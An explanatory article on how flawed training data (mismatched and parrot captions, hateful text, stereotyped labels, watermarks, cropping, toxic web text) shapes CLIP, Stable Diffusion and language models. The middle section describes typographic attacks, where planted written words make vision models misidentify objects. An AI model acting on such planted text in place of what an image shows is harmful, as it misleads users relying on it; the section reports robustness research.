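CLIP only scores how well an image and a caption match, so caption errors in its training data reappear as wrong scores. Developers use this score, called the CLIP score, to classify images, search them and filter training data. A speech recognizer outputs text, so it can reproduce a wrong transcript that is common enough in its training data. In CLIP, the damage depends less on how often a wrong caption recurs than on which features of the image predict it.

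### How CLIP learns from a batch

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length 1 as a vector. Multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding the products gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In each training step, CLIP takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N combinations, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes. The original CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, according to *Linking Representations with Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), so each table of similarities had over a billion entries. Here is an invented one for three pairs:

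| Image | "dog on a beach" | "red sports car" | "bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo of a car | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Photo of soup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The real pairs are on the diagonal. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iN/τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity count. *SLIP* (2025) points out that this is the usual log loss for classification, with the captions in the batch as the classes and the diagonal as the correct answers. With τ = 0.1, the dog photo gives its own caption a probability of 0.82, so its loss is 0.20.

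CLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, by comparing each caption with all the images in its column. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes the full symmetric contrastive loss as the average over both directions and all pairs. Each training step pulls an image toward its own caption in proportion to 1 minus that caption's probability, and pushes it away from every other caption in proportion to that other caption's probability. For the dog photo, the pull is 0.18 and the pushes are 0.11 and 0.07.

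### What three kinds of error do to the loss

For any image in a batch, one caption is its partner and the others are, in effect, random draws from the whole collection. The chance that a particular caption is the partner is therefore proportional to

R = p(caption | image) / p(caption)

which measures how much more often the caption occurs with such an image than with images in general. An ideal model with unlimited data would reach the lowest loss by making exp(s/τ) proportional to R.

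Randomly mismatched captions hardly affect this ideal model. If a share r of the images have captions drawn at random from the collection, the ratio R becomes (1 − r)R + r, which leaves the order of the captions unchanged as long as r is below 1. With 30% mismatched pairs, a ratio of 1,000,000 falls to about 700,000, and a ratio of 1 stays at 1. This matches the classification result for evenly spread errors, except that there are so many possible captions that the limit on the error rate is close to 100%.

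Real models learn from limited data, so mismatches still do some harm. If the captions for the dog and the car were swapped, the dog photo's loss would be 2.20 instead of 0.20, and training would strongly push the model to match the photo with the words "red sports car". Large networks can also memorize such pairs. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, note that correct but difficult pairs also have a high loss, so a high loss alone does not identify a mismatch.

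A stock caption that appears equally often with every kind of image has a ratio of 1, however common it is. Suppose a stock phrase accompanies 5% of all images, while a good description has a probability of 0.1% for a particular photo and one in a billion overall. A caption generator that searched for the most probable text would output the stock phrase, which is 50 times as probable for that photo. For CLIP, however, the ratios are 1 for the phrase and 1,000,000 for the description.

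Shared captions also do harm because the loss counts true matches as wrong. If 0.1% of pairs have the caption "sunset", a large batch contains about 33 of them. Those photos and captions can be combined in 1,089 ways, of which the loss treats 33 as correct and 1,056 as errors. For each photo, the model can do no better than give every copy of the caption a probability of 1/33, which leaves a loss of 3.5. In the caption-to-image direction, training lowers the match between the clearest sunset photo and the word until it is no better than for the other 32.

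Researchers call such combinations false negatives. They also arise when captions differ in wording but not in meaning. *SentZero* (2026) describes the problem for chest X-rays, where a sentence from one patient's report may correctly describe another patient's image. According to *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020), false negatives discard information about meaning and slow down training. *RzenEmbed* (2025) removes captions that are too similar to the correct one from the denominator of the loss. The threshold is hard to choose because captions that differ from the correct one in a single detail are also very similar to it, and these captions teach a model to notice details. In four collections of long captions that *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) examines, the average similarity between two random captions is already 0.84 to 0.88, and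 the average between a caption and its closest neighbor is only slightly higher, at 0.92 to 0.94.

A parrot caption, which repeats words printed in the image, has a very high ratio. For example, a book's title is a rare caption overall but a likely one for a photo of its cover. Suppose 1% of the images are book covers, or about 328 in a batch of 32,768. A model that recognizes covers but can't read them has to spread its guess over 328 captions, so its average loss is about 5.8. A model that reads the title can bring the loss close to zero. The pull is then also close to zero, so the pair teaches the model almost nothing more about what the object looks like. Large batches favor reading, because a batch of 100 would have only about one cover, and recognizing it as a book would be enough to match it to its caption.

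### Printed words in LAION-2B

Parrot captions are very common in web data. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on the images in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and compared the printed words with the captions.

| Measure | All images | Images with printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1,985 million | 1,084 million (54.6%) |
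| Captions that repeat at least one printed word | 33.4% | 61.2% |
| Caption words also printed in the image, exact matches | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| The same, allowing for misread letters | 30.5% | 55.8% |

The second row is calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's introduction gives a share of over 90% and its conclusion gives almost half, but neither figure fits those counts. The true share of caption words printed in the images probably lies between the last two rows, because exact matching misses every word that the software misread, while loose matching accepts some words that only look alike.

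Lin and colleagues tested how much CLIP relies on printed words by painting them out and using one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score again how well the images matched their captions. Images with text originally averaged 0.336. Painting out only the words that also appear in the caption lowered the average to 0.299, while painting out random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.334, so nearly all of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Without the shared words, these images scored lower than images that never had any text, which averaged 0.322.

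The effect varied across images. Some image-caption pairs scored higher without the text because the printed words had nothing to do with the caption, as in the case of a bag with the name "EMILY" on it.

### Models trained on parrot captions

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 3 million pairs. The table shows the results for one type of image encoder, a ResNet-50. The ImageNet column gives the share of photographs that the model assigned to the correct class out of 1,000, and the last column gives the average score over 38 tests.

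| Training pairs | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No printed text | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Printed text in every image | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Printed text, but no caption word among it | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| At least 30% of caption words printed | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| All caption words printed | 1.2% | 10.2% |

The fourth row separates the effect of printed text from that of parrot captions. Every image in that selection contains text, yet the model does almost as well as one trained on random pairs. Accuracy falls sharply only when the captions repeat the text. The same pattern appeared with a second type of encoder and in a comparison of images with and without text on 12 million pairs.

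Images whose captions copy their text are often posters, book covers and slides. A model trained only on them sees few photographs of the animals and objects in ImageNet, which may explain part of the collapse. Captions that consist entirely of printed words also tend to be shorter. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much parrot captions lower accuracy in an ordinary mixture. Removing all images with text from the 12 million pairs raised ImageNet accuracy from 36.0% to 40.9%, which is a better guide to the size of the effect in practice.

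Image-text matching models trained on images containing text learned to recognize printed words. In a test with words on a blank background, they gave the matching word a higher similarity than models trained on images without text.

### How the CLIP score passes on a preference for text

LAION-2B's developers used OpenAI's CLIP to score image-caption pairs and discarded those below 0.28. This removes many mismatched captions, but it favors parrot captions, which repeat text printed in the image. The average image with text scores 0.056 above the cutoff. Without the shared words, it would score only 0.019 above, so many weaker pairs probably passed only because of their text. The filter removes errors that would largely have canceled out, but keeps a pattern that a new model will learn.

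Lin and colleagues found that a high CLIP score can indicate poor training data. They selected pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 when the shared words were painted out. These pairs had an average score of 0.380, the highest of any selection, but a model trained on them classified 0.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Pairs whose score rose when the words were painted out had an average score of 0.326, and a model trained on them classified 12.5% correctly.

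Conceptual 12M, whose developers selected pairs by rules instead of CLIP scores, contains less printed text than LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues found printed text in 37% of its images, compared with 54.6% for LAION-2B, and found that 6.2% of its caption words appeared in the images, compared with 15.4%. The two collections' selection rules also differ in other ways, so the CLIP filter may explain only some of the gap.

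*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. The researchers photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi", and had models choose between the object and the word. They compared copies of one image encoder trained on differently filtered versions of the web dataset CommonPool. The copy trained on unfiltered data chose the object in 88.7% of the photographs, while the copy trained on pairs with high CLIP scores chose it in 71.2%. With the words covered, both were right about 98% of the time. Filters based on the names or typical pictures of ImageNet classes did not cause a drop, so the cause was probably the use of CLIP scores rather than filtering in general. For a larger encoder trained on more data, the CLIP filter lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 57.6%.

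Newer models don't necessarily give printed text more weight than older ones. Lin and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B matched words on a blank background more strongly than OpenAI's original, with an average similarity of 0.368 against 0.317. But in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, a LAION-2B model chose the object 69.2% of the time, while OpenAI's model with the same architecture did so only 39.7% of the time. A model can be good at matching isolated words and still give more weight to the object when the object and text conflict. OpenAI hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell why its models give text so much weight.

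More training also makes the error more likely. One small encoder trained on a filtered web collection identified about 90% of the objects whether or not the handwritten words were visible, probably because it had not learned to read. The same encoder trained on about 100 times as many examples identified 98.9% of the objects when the words were covered but only 79.3% when they were visible.

### Errors caused by written labels

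*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits one of CLIP's developers at OpenAI with noticing early on that the model could read, and with the idea of using this to mislead it. In the paper's best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after someone attached a handwritten note reading "iPod". The Decoder also describes a poodle that CLIP classified as a piggy bank when dollar signs covered the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack, although a price tag or shop sign can cause the same error unintentionally.

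When Westerhoff and colleagues tested the CLIP model that Goh and colleagues had used, it chose the handwritten word over the object in 67% of the photographs. Across 99 image-text models, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more. In these tests, the models could choose only between the object and the written word. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, gave five LAION-2B models a longer list of classes and got similar results. The models named the written word for 31% to 53% of the images, depending on the model and the test set.

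*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, summarizes work that traces the error to specialized attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. It is less clear whether these models encode what a printed word means or mainly what it looks like, a question Wang and Ma (2025) ask in *Textural or Textual*.

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about images. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested several by adding misleading words to photographs and asking which of four objects was present. The table combines their results with those from sticky-note tests, in which the models chose between two options.

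| Model | Tested by | Options | Without misleading text | With misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 97.4% | 81.7% |
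| Claude Sonnet 4 | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | Waseda and colleagues | 4 | 95.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Waseda and colleagues | 4 | 96.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | Waseda and colleagues | 4 | 96.1% | 72.4% |

The strongest commercial models of 2024 and 2025 made few such errors, while smaller open models made many. But the number of parameters only roughly predicts how often a model makes them. Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, but improved at 27 billion. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests, which used questions from Waseda and colleagues, InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% with 8 billion parameters and 53.1% with 14 billion.

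All the LLaVA models use the same image encoder, an OpenAI CLIP model that on its own chose the object in only 33.9% of the photographs. LLaVA with a 34B language model chose it in 84.9%, so the embeddings must still contain enough information for a good language model to identify the object. Replacing the encoder with one that chose the object in 74.8% of the photographs on its own did not make LLaVA more reliable. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question did not help either.

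### When reading is an error

People searching for a book, a brand or a road sign need a model that can read, because the printed words are often the most informative part of such an image. Lin and colleagues experimented with BLIP, a model that can also write captions and answer questions. Pretraining it on images with text instead of a random selection of images raised its accuracy on questions about printed text from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on general questions about photographs from 71.1% to 68.9%. When they used the image-caption pairs that depended most heavily on printed text, accuracy on general questions fell further, to 64.2%, and some of the gain in reading disappeared too.

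Parrot captions, which repeat text printed in the image, can be accurate. For example, a book's title is a reasonable caption for a photo of the book. Reading the text becomes an error when the user asks about the object and the model answers with printed words that don't describe it. Waseda and colleagues give the example of a car's camera system, which must read a sign to report the speed limit but ignore a misleading word elsewhere in the scene when deciding whether the road is clear.

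CLIP can't make this distinction by itself, because it computes an image's embedding without using the question. The same embedding of the apple with the note has to serve questions about both the fruit and the writing. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) addresses this by giving the image encoder an instruction along with the picture. Standard models correctly classified 48.3% of ImageNet photographs that had a wrong word pasted on them, and an instruction to ignore text made the encoder more accurate.

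Training examples determine whether a vision-language model learns when to use text in an image and when to ignore it. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned the 13B version of LLaVA 1.5. Training only on questions about objects, with misleading words in every image, raised accuracy on such questions from 68.3% to 97.6%, but lowered accuracy on questions about text in unaltered images from 54.5% to 15.3%. When the training data also included questions that required reading, the accuracies were 97.0% and 53.2%, respectively. In two other models, updating only the language part worked about as well as updating everything, while updating only the image encoder worked much less well.

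These gains may not carry over fully to real scenes, because the misleading words were added to the training and test images in the same way. After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.0% of object questions correctly on unaltered images and 99.2% when the image contained a misleading word closely related to the object. Since a misleading word should not make a question easier, the model had probably learned that an added word is always a wrong answer, which helps in this test but would not help with a correctly labeled jar.

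## Stereotypes, watermarks and cropped subjects in image models

An image model can learn unwanted behavior from pictures whose captions are accurate. For example, a stock photograph correctly captioned as a factory may have the agency's watermark across the middle, and a model that learns to draw factories from such pictures may draw the watermark too. A filter that compares images with their captions won't catch this, because they match.

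Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators first released in August 2022, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so generating an image is a form of sampling. If 30% of the training images for a kind of prompt have a watermark, about 30% of the generated images should therefore have one too.

In practice the share can be higher. Most people run these models with guidance, a setting that exaggerates whatever distinguishes images for the prompt from images in general. In an idealized calculation, guidance of strength w changes the odds of a feature to

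(odds with this prompt)^w × (odds over all images)^(1 − w)

where w = 1 is ordinary sampling. Suppose 30% of the images for the prompt "news photo" have a watermark, compared with 2% of all images. With w = 2, the odds are (0.3/0.7)² × (0.98/0.02) = 9, so 90% of the generated images have a watermark. A feature that is equally common for every prompt keeps its original share. Real models follow this formula only roughly, but it shows how a minority pattern in correct data can dominate the output.

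### Hateful captions in LAION

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured hateful text in captions from two web collections, sampling 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. An open-source language tool gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful language, language that targets particular people, and aggression. A caption failed if any score was above 0.5.

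The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B, a relative increase of about 15%. The paper's more cautious figure of "nearly 12%" compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M (0.304%) with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B (0.341%). Since LAION-2B is also more than five times as large, the estimated number of such captions rises from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

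It is less clear that size itself caused the higher rate. Birhane and colleagues note that LAION's developers also lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection and may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. The language tool makes mistakes. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists a caption that jokingly begs a man to burn his pants. The tool scored it 0.517 for aggression, high enough to fail. These mistakes affect the comparison less than the rates themselves, because the same tool scored both collections.

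LAION's developers supplied a filter for unsafe content, but it checked only the image. Among the LAION-2B images it rated as safe, 0.24% had captions that scored above 0.5 for hateful language, compared with 6.25% among the images it flagged. Removing every flagged image would therefore leave over half of the hateful captions in place. Some extremely toxic captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. The researchers recommend filtering on both text and image.

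### Face photographs and the label "criminal"

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested how 14 published CLIP-style models trained on the two collections classify portraits of 597 people. The people had stated their own race and gender, and all were photographed in the same gray T-shirt with a neutral expression. For each portrait, each model chose the best match among eight phrases that began "a photo of a …" and ended in "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

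The table shows how often two of the architectures chose "criminal". The small one, ViT-B/32, has 151 million parameters, and the large one, ViT-L/14, has 428 million.

| Group | Small, LAION-400M | Small, LAION-2B | Large, LAION-400M | Large, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5% | 79.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino men | 98.1% | 51.0% | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White men | 89.3% | 33.3% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
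| Asian men | 88.9% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 28.9% |
| Black women | 81.5% | 8.2% | 21.2% | 41.4% |
| Latina women | 16.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| White women | 9.4% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 23.3% |
| Asian women | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

With the larger collection, the rate fell for every group in the small model and rose for every group in the large one. The paper's abstract reports increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men in the large model, but these are percentage points. ViT-B/16, another small architecture, mostly followed the small model's pattern. The evidence for an increase in large models comes from a single architecture.

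Much of the change was a switch between the labels "criminal" and "suspicious person". When the large model's training data grew, "criminal" replaced "suspicious person" for Black men. The share labeled "suspicious person" fell by 65 percentage points, while the share labeled "human being" rose by only 1. In the small model, the share of Black women labeled "criminal" fell, but the share labeled "suspicious person" rose by 62 points. If we count both labels as offensive, the large model got worse mainly for women. The share matched with "human being" fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women, but rose by 50 points for Asian men.

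The large model's rate for "human being" across all the portraits fell from 18.6% to 9.4%, according to the earlier version of the study. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would have seen an improvement.

Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, sentence or model could easily reverse such results. The test's options also don't include a natural description of a portrait, since few people would caption one "a photo of a human being". Frontal photographs of unsmiling people in identical clothes may resemble police photographs, which could raise the rate of "criminal" for everyone. But neither problem obviously explains the gaps between groups, because the clothing, expression and options were the same for all of them. Among men, Black men had the highest rate of "criminal" with each of the three architectures and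 both collections.

The models almost never chose the animal labels. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of selecting image-text data, similarly reports that its models gave human faces a non-human label in at most 0.1% of cases for any group. This kind of mislabeling drew public attention in 2015, when Google's photo app labeled two Black people as gorillas. In these tests, associations with crime were far more common.

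### Linking stereotypes to word counts

These face tests compare whole collections, so they can't show which training pairs produced an association. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by labeling the people in all the LAION-400M images they could still download, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Detection software found about 200 million people who were large enough in the picture to classify. Three vision-language models labeled the apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity of people in a sample. The researchers trained classifiers mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, then used those classifiers to label the rest.

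Because a classifier assigned these labels, two people checked a sample of 648 images. They found no cases where it confused men and women, although it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. For race and ethnicity, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect) averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the categories themselves are partly subjective.

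Girrbach and colleagues selected captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole collection. The share of men was 57% higher than expected, the share of people labeled Black was 51% higher, and the share of people labeled Middle Eastern was 206% higher. The share of people labeled White was 22% lower. These counts do not distinguish suspects from police officers, lawyers or victims. Many of the captions may be accurate, but a model trained on them can learn to connect a person's appearance with crime.

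The study then tested how well such counts predict a model's gender bias. The researchers used more than 2,600 words for people, mostly social roles and occupations, that each occur at least 100 times in the captions. The method has four steps:

1. For each word, they took the captioned images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share showing women. If 1,000 such images had "sailor" in the caption and 100 of them showed women, the share would be 10%.
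2. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, using the average similarity.
3. For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", kept those with one person of clear gender, and calculated the share of women.
4. They drew the best straight line through the points, with the share from the captions on one axis and the model's bias on the other.

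R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, depending on which pictures of people were used. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not labeled White.

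The paper summarizes this as the line predicting 60 to 70% of the gender bias, but balancing the data would not necessarily remove that much. R² measures how well the data predicts which words lean toward men or women. It doesn't measure how much the model exaggerates those leanings. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, the line would fit perfectly, with an R² of 1, even though the model would be twice as biased as its data.

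The researchers also did not change the data and train a new model, so the link is a correlation. For Stable Diffusion, the link is also indirect. The versions they tested were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expect to resemble LAION-400M. These versions also process prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on an unpublished collection. If that collection also shows mostly male sailors, LAION's counts would predict the output even if much of the bias came from the encoder. Changing the LAION images for half of the words and retraining would show whether those images cause the bias, because if they do, only the outputs for those words should change.

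### Getty Images watermarks

Picture agencies such as Getty Images watermark the preview images on their websites and provide a clean copy to customers who buy a license. Stability AI accepts that it trained its Stable Diffusion model on at least some images from Getty's sites. Getty sued, and the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) contains unusually detailed evidence about an unwanted pattern in a model's output.

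Experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion draws Getty's watermark because it was trained on images that had one. They also agreed that the model probably draws the watermark only if it appears on many different training images with different captions. A model trained many times on a single watermarked photograph would memorize the whole photograph. Raunak and colleagues' translation models likewise repeated wrong targets that the training data paired with many different sentences.

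Getty's side tried to make several versions of the model produce watermarks. The prompts included captions from Getty's website, reworded captions and short phrases such as "Vector art spaceship" and "Obama, news photo".

| Version | Released | Watermarked images that Getty obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | August 2022 | Getty Images watermarks, and iStock watermarks with "vector art" |
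| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Getty Images watermarks only |
| SDXL 1.0 | July 2023 | One image, of Donald Glover |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Three images of a stadium in Brisbane |

iStock is a stock-image site that Getty owns. Its watermark appeared with "vector art" and Getty's own with "news photo", which fits the idea that the model learned each watermark together with the kind of picture that carries it. One of the experts, Professor Brox, thought that "news photo" raised the chance of a watermark because Getty's websites contain so many news photographs.

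It was much harder to get watermarks from the last two versions. Getty's side tried 2,600 times with prompts designed to produce them, and every attempt failed. The four images in the table came from separate experiments. Better filtering is probably the reason. From version 1.2 on, the developers left out images that a detector rated as more than 50% likely to have a watermark, though the experts agreed that even the best filter misses some. In March 2023, after a development version of SDXL had produced a Getty watermark, Stability's staff discussed in an internal chat how the company was removing watermarked images from the training data. Other parts of the training also changed between versions, so filtering may not account for the whole decline.

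No one knows how often ordinary users got a watermark. Getty chose its prompts to produce them, so the experts thought its results probably overstated the problem. Stability used 1,000 prompts from real users to generate 4,000 images with each of four versions, including 1.4 and 2.1, and found no watermarks. The experts thought this probably understated the problem, because the prompts came from a collection that leans toward artistic images. The sample was also small. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, a sample of 4,000 would probably contain none, but the 170 million images that users of Stability's DreamStudio service had reportedly made by October 2022 would include about 17,000.

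Users had complained about watermarks they hadn't tried to produce. One asked version 2.1 for a "photo of two girls hugging" and got a distorted Getty watermark. Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported that half of the images had something like Getty's gray stamp, which remained even when the user told the model to avoid text.

Getty had to prove only that each version had produced at least one such image in the United Kingdom. The judge found this likely for versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1, partly because of evidence that real users write "news photo" and "vector art" in their prompts. She found no evidence for Getty's suggestion that Stable Diffusion users paste in Getty's long captions.

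Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) explains that Getty's claim that the model had reproduced identical trademarks succeeded for some iStock watermarks from the 1.x versions that Stability offered through its own services, but failed for the Getty Images mark because the model had distorted the lettering. The court also found some infringement under a rule that covers similar marks. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes all of these infringements as specific and quite limited instances from early versions.

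The judge rejected a separate copyright claim because the model's parameters do not store Getty's pictures and so are not infringing copies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement* adds that in December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal this point. The copyright and trade mark findings are technically compatible, since a model can learn a mark that recurs across many photographs without storing a copy of any of them.

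### Cut-off heads and SDXL's crop coordinates

Developers can also add an unwanted pattern to good data. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often drew a person or animal with the top of the head missing. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the technical report on a later version, attributes this to how the training software prepared the images.

All images in a batch must have the same dimensions, so the software shrinks each image until the shorter side fits and then cuts a square from a random position along the longer side. If a portrait is 512 pixels wide and 768 pixels high, with the top of the head 64 pixels below the upper edge, the square can start anywhere from 0 to 256 pixels down. It cuts into the head whenever it starts more than 64 pixels down, which happens in three quarters of cases. The caption remains "portrait of a woman", so the model learns that such portraits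 often lack the top of the head.

SDXL's developers kept the random cropping but gave the model two extra numbers with each training image, the number of pixels cropped from the top and the number cropped from the left. The model can then learn to associate missing heads with heavy cropping at the top rather than with portraits in general. To generate an image, the software sets both numbers to zero, so the model produces a picture like the training images that were not cropped at the top or left. Neither number measures cropping at the bottom or right, so a tall subject could still lose its feet.

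The report's only numerical ablation, a test of what one component contributes, is for a related method that gives the model each image's original size as another input. Many web images are small and become blurry when enlarged, but discarding every image under 256 pixels would have removed 39% of the developers' data, so they used this method instead. To test it, they trained three models on ImageNet to generate images of 512 by 512 pixels and scored the results by FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

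| Training data | FID |
|---|---|
| Only images of at least 512 pixels on each side (about 70,000) | 43.84 |
| All images, without their original size | 39.76 |
| All images, with their original size | 36.53 |

Keeping the small images helped, and giving the model their sizes helped further. For cropping, the report offers only example pictures. In one set, the developers changed the crop numbers on the same model, and the subject moved within the frame as expected. This is good evidence that the model learned what the numbers mean. The report also compares SDXL's pictures with those of versions 1.5 and 2.1. But it doesn't count cut-off heads, and SDXL is a much larger model with other changes to its training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the crop numbers.

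### Which problems remain in newer generators

SDXL 1.0 and version 1.6 were still in use in spring 2025, when Stability collected 10,000 of their users' prompts for the Getty trial. By then, watermarks had become rare in these models, and SDXL had a remedy for cut-off heads. Stereotypes are more persistent. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied people's biases in judging character from faces. It found that Stable Diffusion models learn these biases too, and that in SDXL-Turbo, a faster variant, they interact with racial bias. CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler social biases.

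These tests do not cover generators first released in 2025 or 2026, so they support only predictions about those models. Watermarks and cut-off heads should be easier to fix, because a detector can find most visible watermarks and the developer's own software can record where it cropped each image. A model that draws nearly every sailor as a man is harder to correct, because no single picture of a male sailor is an error a filter could remove. The developer would have to decide what mix of pictures to use, and filters that remove offensive material can also change which groups appear in the data.

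## Toxic text, page boilerplate and corrupted strings in language models

A language model trained on raw web text learns to predict each token from the text before it, but nobody has checked whether the text is a good example of writing. The supervision is therefore weak, even though every target token matches what was on the page.

The preceding text usually indicates what kind of page a target comes from, so a model can learn that abuse follows abuse in some forums and that cooking instructions follow a list of ingredients. Bad text in the training data then affects the response to an ordinary prompt only to the extent that the prompt resembles what came before the bad text. Suppose that 2% of the pages in a corpus are abusive. Most continuations of an abusive sentence may be abusive too, but almost no continuations of a list of ingredients would be. After an opening quotation mark in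 a story about a quarrel, the share might be 5%, and a model that samples its output would then write abuse about once in 20 attempts.

### Toxic output from harmless prompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, wrote toxic text. They split about 100,000 sentences from the web in half, used the first halves as prompts, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the text with the Perspective API, an automatic tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. The tool makes mistakes, and it overrates the toxicity of text in African American English. The models wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of the harmless prompts.

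A rate of 50% in 25 attempts corresponds to about 2.7% per attempt if every prompt carries the same risk, and to a higher average if some prompts are riskier than others. The prompts were also more likely than ordinary text to lead to toxic output. Gehman and colleagues took half of their sentences from those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so more than a third of the harmless first halves came from toxic sentences. The harmless prompts that led every model to write highly toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off inside a phrase such as "full of".

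To test the influence of the data, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents that were either all non-toxic or all toxic. The table shows how often each version wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further trained on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
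| Further trained on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The training text changes the output, but further training on non-toxic text did not erase what GPT-2 had learned earlier. The model still wrote something toxic for nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts.

### Removing toxic pages before training

A developer can also remove toxic pages before training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested this on C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages, using several cutoffs of the Perspective score. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, then fine-tuned it and tested it on questions from many subjects.

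| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in average question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic ones | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

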